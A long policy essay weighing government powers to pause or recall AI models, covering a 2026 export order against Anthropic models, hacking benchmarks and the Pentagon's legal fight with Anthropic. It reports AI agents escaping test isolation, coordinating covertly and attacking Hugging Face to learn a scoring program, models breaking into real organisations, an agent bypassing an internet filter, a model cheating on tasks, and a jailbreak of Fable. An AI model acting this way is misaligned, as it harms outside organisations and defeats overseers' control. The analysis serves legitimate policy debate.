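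But it is only a partial answer to Barnett, who worries about what happens once dangerous training becomes cheap. If the world's output of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, Plan A might have governments cap and tax the devices, or have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI. Alexander expects that to happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 and make them publish their research instead, so that others could build comparable models. That would spread power more widely, but better algorithms let people train the same model with fewer chips, so publishing them would make the chip limits harder to enforce.

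Chips are also harder to supervise than medicines or uranium. An inspector can check that a power station is using its uranium to make electricity without knowing what anybody does with the electricity. AI chips have many uses, so an inspector who knows where they are still has to find out what they are used for. Plan A deals with this by making data centres prove what code they run, which could expose more about their customers' work than counting the chips would.

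Carlsmith, who supports restraint, partly agrees with Barnett. In a March 2026 essay, he estimates that a large coalition of countries could control chips well enough to be reasonably confident for a few years that nobody was building a world-ending system. He is much more doubtful about a pause of several decades, because algorithms would keep improving. Barnett also thinks a police state would be necessary only for a pause of more than a few decades, so they disagree less about enforcement than about whether a pause would stay short.

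Carlsmith would try to keep a pause short by replacing the single pause with limits at each new level of capability and realistic conditions for moving to the next. He warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety, the kind of requirement Barnett expects would make a pause endless. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and using sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. Those measures would reassure Barnett more than a campaigner's promise that the pause is meant to be temporary.

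However, it's hard to write restart conditions that rival countries would accept. A regulator may need to see a company's technical secrets to judge whether its next model is safe. Within one country, the company can show them to officials who do not compete with it. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show them to an international body whose staff might pass them to China. Governments might therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree to let anyone restart, which would make Barnett's endless pause more likely.

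People also disagree about whether a pause would make tyranny more or less likely. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state, and claimed that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another, Wei Dai, replied that he arguably had and his parents definitely had. He thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. If he is right, Belrose and Barnett need to show that a pause is more likely to lead to tyranny than continuing without one, not just that it could.

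Very little of this applies to a power to recall one model. A government can order a company to switch off its servers without a world government and without monitoring home computers. The worry about proof does apply. Under the Kill Switch Act, for example, an order would never expire, so officials who insisted on complete proof of safety could keep a model offline for good. But people could still use other models, and companies could keep developing new ones.

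### Rules for the public and power for insiders

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to regulate frontier models. Howard thinks such rules would make the most powerful technology in the world available only to insiders. Nobody can build a general-purpose model that is useful for everything except harm, just as nobody can build such a computer. If the law requires a company to ensure that its model is safe, the company can't release the model itself. It has to offer a restricted service, like ChatGPT, while its own staff keep access to the full version.

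The staff then have a growing advantage, because they can study the full model, modify it and use it to build a better one. People who want power will try to join the few companies that have such models, steal the models or get jobs in the agencies that regulate them. Howard suggests that a board with the final say over licences could become the most powerful group in the world. He would rather regulate how people use AI, for example by requiring disclosure and sometimes safety checks before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure. He also thinks open-source models would make everyone safer, because many more experts could use them to find and counter threats.

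The return of Mythos 5 in June 2026, for approved organisations only, fits this description quite well. But Anthropic had restricted the model before the government ordered anything. Access to the strongest models can therefore be unequal even without regulation, because a company that thinks its model is dangerous has its own reasons to restrict it.

Howard's alternative also has a gap. He argues that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. Howard could reply that running an agent counts as using a model. His rules on use would then have to cover what companies do internally, which would make them more like the rules on development that he rejects.

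The best reply to Howard's fear of licensing boards is Carlsmith's point that a domestic regulator need not control any AI itself. It would not gain the abilities of the models it judged, and companies could still compete and keep secrets from each other. This addresses the concern about the regulator's own power, but companies could keep their best models for themselves unless the regulator limited training and internal use as well as release.

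Howard's objection applies strongly to a narrow power of recall, because an order like the one against Fable takes a model away from customers but lets the developer keep using it to build the next one. A halt to all frontier training would leave insiders with their existing advantage but would slow its growth.

An international halt has a different problem, because no neutral body exists to order and lift it. Governments might merge their AI work into one giant project, or one country might enforce the rules through military dominance. Carlsmith says such concentration of power is among his central concerns about restraint. But an unrestrained race could also end with one winner. Alexander fears that the winning company would gradually merge with the most ruthless parts of its government. He reports that the planners of Plan A forecast about ten companies in 2035 with at least a quarter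 of the leader's computing power, spread over three to six countries. He is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models and drop the rules that spread power, which Tabarrok would expect it to do.

### Military and intelligence work

A pause that stopped companies but let the armed forces carry on could leave a government with the strongest AI just as citizens were losing influence over it. Even dictators have needed people to grow food, run factories and fight, which has given ordinary people some influence over their rulers. A government with AI workers and soldiers would need its people much less. For this reason, some people in the AI safety community think it is dangerous that pause campaigns seldom mention military or intelligence work. They say this is partly because safety groups want to keep working with governments.

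In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo says that most people who campaign for a pause want it to cover the leading companies. He agrees that the rules politicians find acceptable might exempt those companies, and says his disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. But he was talking about companies, and campaigners can insist that a pause cover all of them without mentioning the army.

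A better reply is that leaving companies alone would not restrain the armed forces either. A government can regulate companies lightly and still spend heavily on military AI. The armed forces also depend on commercial research, so a halt to commercial training would probably slow them down too. This reply doesn't help much when a government recalls only one public model, since the developer could keep supplying it to the armed forces.

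An international pause would have to cover military work explicitly, and countries would need a way to check that others were complying. Carlsmith recalls that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite an international ban, because there was no effective way to verify compliance. Military AI research could be at least as hard to find, especially if it used few chips. Governments may be more willing to talk to campaigners who don't mention military work, but those campaigners are omitting one of the hardest parts of the agreement they want.

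### Free speech

In October 2026 the Cato Institute objected that a power to halt models can be used for censorship. People use AI models to write, argue and find information, and the institute says the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the US, protects much of this. A president who disliked a model's political answers could call the model dangerous and have it withdrawn. If the government didn't have to publish its reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was protecting them or censoring the model. The institute also cites a White House official's threat to use export controls again on companies that don't "cooperate".

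This objection applies more to a power over individual models than to a global pause, because officials could use the first to target a model whose answers they dislike. A global pause would stop frontier training at every company, whatever its models say. But a long one would still threaten free speech if, as Barnett expects, governments had to stop scientists from publishing better algorithms.

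A company can still sue if the government hides its reasoning, though secrecy makes it harder to prove that officials acted because of a model's opinions. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order without waiting for a published explanation, so the institute overstates the case when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts.

The natural reply is that a safety rule can address what a model enables people to do, whatever its opinions. A model that helps people break into hospital computers is equally dangerous whether it is left-wing or right-wing. The Cato Institute accepts that the government should deal with such dangers. It objects that no statute limits officials to the riskier uses of AI, so its argument is more against unlimited discretion than against every power to halt a model.

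Even a recall made for honest safety reasons removes a lot of harmless speech, because the model that helps hackers also answers questions about history and politics. An order to block only the dangerous capability would be easier to defend. Refusing the government any such power would not end the risk of censorship, since, as Howard points out, a company can also shape what people believe if they get most of their information through its model. But a company whose products need the government's goodwill has a reason to make its model more polite about the president, and it may do so before any official asks, which would leave no order for anyone to challenge in court.

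## Whether halting a model makes AI safer

Even an honest and lawful order to halt a model may not make anyone safer. Attackers may have another model that is nearly as good, and defenders may need the one that officials took away. The order of June 2026 is the best test so far, but it lasted only 18 days and nobody knows what would have happened without it. Researchers have measured how well the models hack and how many software flaws they find, but most claims about how the order changed the danger are predictions.

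### What attackers could still use

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most useful comparison. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", involves technology that runs industrial equipment. Each model got ten attempts.

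| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the newer version with GPT-5.5. Krikorian cites three completions for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, which makes the models look almost equal. His figure for Mythos Preview matches the earlier version's result, but according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners received the newer, stronger version.

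Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because two equally good models could easily score six and three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead, though the margins of error overlap. Neither comparison included Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

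Epoch AI also separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Its advantage at finding flaws is less clear, because earlier models were already good at that. Anthropic was probably right when it said other public models could find the flaws in Amazon's demonstration, but finding flaws is the skill in which its lead was smallest.

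Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these routinely, but writing one is closer to writing an exploit than to spotting a flaw. The shutdown may therefore have taken something useful from attackers who could get past Fable's safeguards. How much it took from them is uncertain, since Moussouris said the prompts supported defensive work.

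Two Chinese companies also released open-weight models around the time of the order: Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and, days later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Two security firms rated GLM-5.2 level with leading US models on some benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Government testers rated it lower. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matches the best closed models of four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and a model almost seven months older on simulated networks. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

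An attacker who wanted the best exploits would therefore have been worse off without Mythos in June, but perhaps not for long. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expected open models to be less than a year behind and thought a ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while". In August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

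Halting the leading model can slow competitors that learn by copying it, because it deprives them of training material. One of the security firms, Graphistry, suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But both of those models stayed online in June.

### What defenders lost

People who repair software want the same skills. Mozilla reports in *The zero-days are numbered* that it ran an early version of Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release. Its earlier work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. The new model probably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

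Epoch AI found the same difficulty on a larger scale. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to its programme for securing software, so some of the increase may reflect spending that would also have helped find flaws with older models. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

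Mozilla concludes that software has a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now hope to find them all. Most projects, however, are behind on fixing the flaws. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 97, about 6%, according to Krikorian. Most of the flaws were not working exploits. Maintainers with such a backlog can manage for a few weeks without new reports, but they may badly miss a model that helps them write patches. AI Village adds that many open-source developers who rely on AI coding agents are not US citizens, so an order aimed at foreigners hit them directly.

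Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the 14 June open letter against the order, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. Nearly 150 people had signed it by Tuesday. They argued that the order took tools from defenders without removing the risk, because similar capability was available elsewhere.

They know the field well, but the two halves of their argument are in tension. If attackers could switch from Fable to GPT-5.5, most defenders could too, and neither group lost much. If Fable was hard to replace, both groups lost more. The best answer is that attackers have more alternatives. A defender at a bank will follow the rules, as one security executive pointed out to SC Media, while a criminal can use a stolen account or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

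Fable had also been public for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. The lasting harm to defenders may come from how the order ended, with tighter safeguards on Fable. Moussouris said that any fix for Amazon's jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders, and the tighter safeguards did interfere with some routine coding.

### Which laboratory the order slowed

A halt aimed at one company also changes who leads. Some people in the AI safety community hope that a careful laboratory will get well ahead, then use its lead to slow down and make its systems safe as AI takes over more of the research. Many of them thought Anthropic was the best candidate. On this view, the June order restricted the wrong company. It took Anthropic's two strongest models offline while OpenAI's stayed available, and it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using those two models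 even for internal research.

The size of this loss depends on how much the models speed up research. In an informal survey, Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that figure is much too high if it means what it seems to mean. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates that if Anthropic's employees lost all AI assistance, they would have to work about 1.55 times as fast at everything, including meetings, for the company to be no worse off. He calls this a guess with low confidence and low precision.

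Todd agrees with him in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointing out that the people who answered the survey tended to be those who used AI most, and that software engineers in an earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, used a different method, starting from an eightfold rise in the average amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. People write more code when it takes less effort, so the real gain must be smaller than eightfold. The simplest version of METR's formula gives a twofold gain (the cube root of eight) if coding was a third of a researcher's work before AI, and an almost threefold gain if it was half.

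Faster staff do not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Greenblatt allows for this by raising the staff's speed-up to the power of 0.55, which turns 1.55 into about 1.27. He attributes only two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs. Overall progress is then about 1.18 times as fast as it would be without AI assistance:

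$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.55^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.18$$

At that rate, losing all AI assistance for 18 days would have set Anthropic back a little under three days. Even using the staff's fourfold figure, the delay would have been only about eight days. Anthropic could still use Opus 4.8, so the actual delay was probably smaller. A year-long order would matter more, since on Greenblatt's numbers it could cause a delay of up to about two months, and a safety-minded company might be counting on a lead of only a few months.

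The June order therefore did little to slow Anthropic's research, unless foreign researchers left over it. The objection is stronger against a long halt of one company, but it still depends on Anthropic using its lead for safety, and people who distrust the company's part in the race do not accept that it would.

### Whether companies began to hide what their models can do

A company that fears a shutdown could make its next model look weak, and it could also test the model less. The company cannot report a dangerous ability it never looked for, and an outside tester's finding can become the reason for a shutdown.

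A company could also stop training its models to do security work. Unlike hiding an ability that remains, this would make the models less dangerous, but also less useful. Stamos feared this outcome, telling Axios that officials had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

There is no clear public case of a company doing any of these things because of the order, and some companies did the opposite by disclosing dangerous capabilities in their models. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was its most capable release yet and had improved at hacking and biology. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, METR reported that Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that another model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first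 to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because customers and investors like powerful models. The Chinese security company 360 announced that it had a tool equal to Mythos, but that is only its own claim. These announcements show that fear of the government has not stopped companies from advertising what their models can do. Companies could still be hiding other abilities, since outsiders would not know about any that were hidden successfully.

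Officials could also misjudge a model when the company hides nothing. Mythos Preview had three completions in AISI's first test and six in its second, and the only announced difference was that the second test used a newer version of the model. A review that relies on one early version could badly underestimate the model the company later sells. Testers would need to see the final version and compare their results with the company's own.

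### How allies and China reacted

Critics predicted that the order would drive allies to build their own frontier models. Such projects take years, so it is too early to say whether the critics were right. In the short run, allies kept cooperating with the United States. By early July the European Union had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly warned about AI hacking. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Allied governments evidently still shared the American worry about these models, which they would need to do for any joint restriction, but neither step shows that they trust Washington to keep supplying them.

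Stamos and others also argued that Chinese developers and hackers would not give up similar tools just because an American company had to. GLM-5.2 is evidence for this. The closest thing to restraint by a Chinese developer was Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 for testing and strengthening its controls. A short delay gives defenders some warning, but the controls will not last once the parameters are public.

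Z.ai also has strong commercial reasons not to wait much longer. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in mid-July. A US order cannot change those incentives, so slowing Chinese open-weight models would require Chinese rules or an agreement with Beijing.

### A breach that a power over releases would have missed

The July attack on Hugging Face involved a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

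The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The power to block or recall a release would not have helped, because the attack came from a test, with no release to block and no customers to cut off. A pre-release review might not have helped either, because a developer can run tests like this one before it shows the model to the government.

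Government power over internal testing would have applied to the incident, but an order to halt might still have come too late. OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop until a week after the attack ended, and by then it was already moving to contain the agents. Better isolation and live monitoring would have done more than an order on 20 July, though the order would have mattered if OpenAI had refused to act.

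On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. While Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5, an American employee could still have run the same faulty test without violating it.

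### The pauses that laboratories imposed on themselves

After these incidents, both companies stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

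Unlike the June order, these pauses covered training and testing, where the agents had escaped. They took no existing product away from customers. The companies could also choose what to stop, because they knew which activities had gone wrong. Anthropic stopped the type of evaluation that had caused its breaches and the training it considered most dangerous, while OpenAI paused a whole category of training for its newest models.

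OpenAI's August pause seems to have ended before the company could reliably contain its agents. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which also suggests that containment was unreliable.

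This time OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which is a better test than a set date. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident, and its competitors can keep training while it waits. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In that case, the company itself held back the kind of model that a power to block releases is meant to stop.

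These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop without being forced to, but not that they will stop for long enough or before something has gone wrong.

### When a halt reduces danger

A halt mostly gives people time, so its value depends on whether they can use it. Suppose maintainers patched those 97 flaws in the roughly seven weeks between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and late May. At that pace, they would patch about 36 more during an 18-day halt, out of roughly 1,500 still open. To protect people this way, a government would have to halt the model for much longer or pay for much more patching. It could also let defenders keep the model while the public waits, as it did when Mythos 5 returned to selected organisations. But a list of approved organisations will leave out many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

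The model also has to give attackers something they cannot easily get elsewhere. Testers can check this by running the alleged jailbreak on rival models and on the best open-weight ones. If those models do equally well, officials should restrict all the models they can reach or none of them. If only one model produces working exploits, officials have a good case for halting it alone. In June the benchmarks pointed to a real gap between models in writing exploits, but nobody published evidence that Amazon's jailbreak gave users access to the extra capability.

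The timing of a halt matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after release. For a model on the developer's own servers, officials usually have time to check before ordering a halt.

When the danger lies inside the laboratory, a halt has to cover training and testing, and officials have to hear about problems quickly. Companies will report problems sooner if they do not expect to lose their best product over a minor flaw. The safety case for forcing OpenAI to stop its riskiest agent runs after the July attack would have been stronger than the case for recalling Fable. The agents had already attacked a real company, no customer would have lost a product, and the September incident suggests that OpenAI restarted too soon. However, officials might not have chosen a better time to restart, because they would have relied largely on OpenAI's own engineers to tell them whether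 the new containment worked.

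## How likely abuse is, and how it compares with the danger from AI

Officials who rely on a company's own engineers can make honest mistakes about a danger, but many people are more afraid that officials will use the power to halt models dishonestly. The best evidence about such abuse comes from a dispute in which nobody halted a model. Starting in February 2026, the Trump administration tried to cut Anthropic off from government work and much of its private business, and judges on two courts have examined the administration's reasons.

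### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and officials did not treat these limits as a security problem. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

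That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

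On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. It is hard to believe both that a company is too dangerous to buy from and that the country can't do without it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

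The official justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic has no such access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also gave as a reason that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

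Hegseth had used two laws, and the difference in their wording later mattered a great deal. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March.

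### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, had given it no hearing, and had stretched section 3252 to cover a supplier that was merely stubborn. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), her order cancelled the section 3252 designation, the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and the instructions that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive. The Pentagon could still buy from other suppliers.

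In Washington, three appeals judges refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude not to do certain tasks, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, she thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it, because otherwise the government could use the label on any contractor that enforced terms it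 disliked.

CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, complaining that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.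 For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but it cannot stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on other work.

The judges also disagreed about motive, although they had largely the same evidence. The Washington majority pointed out that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and broke with it only over a contract term. Lin relied on the officials' own words and on their continued interest in working with a supposed saboteur. Both accounts could be partly right, because a customer can have a real quarrel with a supplier and then punish it for complaining in public. Lin was also judging a wider set of penalties. The evidence of punishment is strongest for the ban on private dealings, because removing Claude from defence systems would have been enough to solve the contract problem.

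The Pentagon's practical worry had some basis. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and on the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. That evidence looks weaker in Lin's account, because the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, accepts that officials cannot end judicial review by mentioning national security. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a military supplier that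 keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll.

### How well the courts restrained the government

Lin stopped the most damaging measure within a month. When she refused the government a further delay in August, she noted that it had been complying for more than five months without identifying any harm. The government obeyed her even though it disagreed, which puts it some distance from tyranny.

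But the litigation shows four weaknesses that a power to halt would share. The most obvious is delay. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, while the export restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A company that loses its main product for three weeks may find that the halt ends before a judge rules on it, and it will have a strong reason to settle instead of suing.

Officials can also try several laws at once. Anthropic had to defeat both designations, while the government "only had to win once", in the words of Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Officials could do the same if a shutdown law left the export route open, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

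Procedural safeguards turned out to be weaker than their wording suggests. The 2018 law requires certain steps before a designation, and Hegseth's department skipped them. The D.C. Circuit majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Advocates who want notice, written reasons or independent tests before a halt should therefore ask Congress to make any order issued without them void.

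The remaining weakness is that motive is hard to prove. Trump and Hegseth said publicly what they thought of Anthropic, which made Lin's finding much easier to reach, yet the Washington majority still did not find retaliation. A more discreet official with the same motive would write a memo citing only security risks, and judges who have said they owe the executive deference on national security would probably accept it.

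The Washington ruling should also worry people whose main concern is safety rather than contracts. If training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it, a developer can lose defence work for building in the kind of restriction that safety researchers ask for. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review think the same reasoning could reach a supplier that merely pushes software updates or can cut off customers who don't pay. The ruling covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, so other agencies can still buy Claude, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes.

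### Pressure through consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. According to the Cato Institute, the commission intends to act against AI companies when it considers ideological bias in their models to be a deceptive practice. That would be reasonable if a company advertised a neutral assistant while secretly training it to favour one party, because the company would be deceiving its customers. In most cases, though, the commissioners would first have to decide what a neutral answer about abortion or immigration looks like, and any answer they chose would suit some political views better than others.

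The commission could not take a model offline overnight, because it would normally have to win a case or negotiate a settlement. But it can get a model destroyed. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, required the company to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Investigations are also expensive for the company, even when they lead to no action. The commission is reportedly also investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the same agency may be judging a company's safety and its model's politics at the same time.

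### What a president can already do

Several other laws already give a president some control over AI companies.

| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Demanding a licence before foreigners receive controlled technology, if necessary by a letter to one company | There has to be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking transactions that involve foreign interests, after the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and the Act exempts "informational materials" |
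| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, allocating materials and facilities, and demanding information from industry | Congress wrote it to obtain production, not to stop it |
| Supply-chain laws | Excluding a supplier from certain government contracts | They do not cover private customers |
| FTC Act | Investigating and suing over unfair or deceptive practices | Cases are slow, and the commission has to prove them |

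The export power is the only one in the table that has taken a frontier model offline, and officials will be tempted to use it again. Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that it took effect at once, leaving no time for a lawsuit. According to the Cato Institute, Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic and is now vice chair of the White House's AI task force, threatened to use it on companies that don't "cooperate". He didn't say what cooperation means, which makes the threat more troubling.

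The emergency law is harder to use. In 2020 Trump used it to try to ban the video app TikTok, but federal judges stopped him, partly because the law exempts informational materials. An AI company would argue that the exemption also covers its model's answers. The government might have more success restricting a model's parameters, or restricting access for foreign customers it could link to a hostile state.

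The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers. Biden used the Act's information-gathering section in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Hegseth's threat went further, because he wanted a version of Claude that Anthropic did not sell. The Act's regulations allow a supplier to reject an order for something it does not supply, so Anthropic would have had a decent defence. An official could also try to slow a particular laboratory without ordering it to halt, by diverting computing power from it to defence work. Nobody has tested whether the Act permits this.

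None of these laws clearly allows a president to stop an American company from training a model in the United States or offering it only to Americans. A president could claim broader emergency authority, but the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a statute authorizing it.

Whether advocates would be handing over a new power therefore depends on the kind of halt. For recalls and restrictions on access, much of the power already exists, and Congress is mainly choosing whether to limit it. The Atlantic Council points out that a president can undo limits set by the executive as easily as they were made, so only Congress can make them last. Authority to stop training or internal use would be mostly new. Even a recall law would add some power, since a judge might doubt that using a model counts as an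 export but would not have that doubt about a statute that mentions shutdowns. An abusive order would then be harder to challenge in court, unless the statute also specified when shutdowns are illegal.

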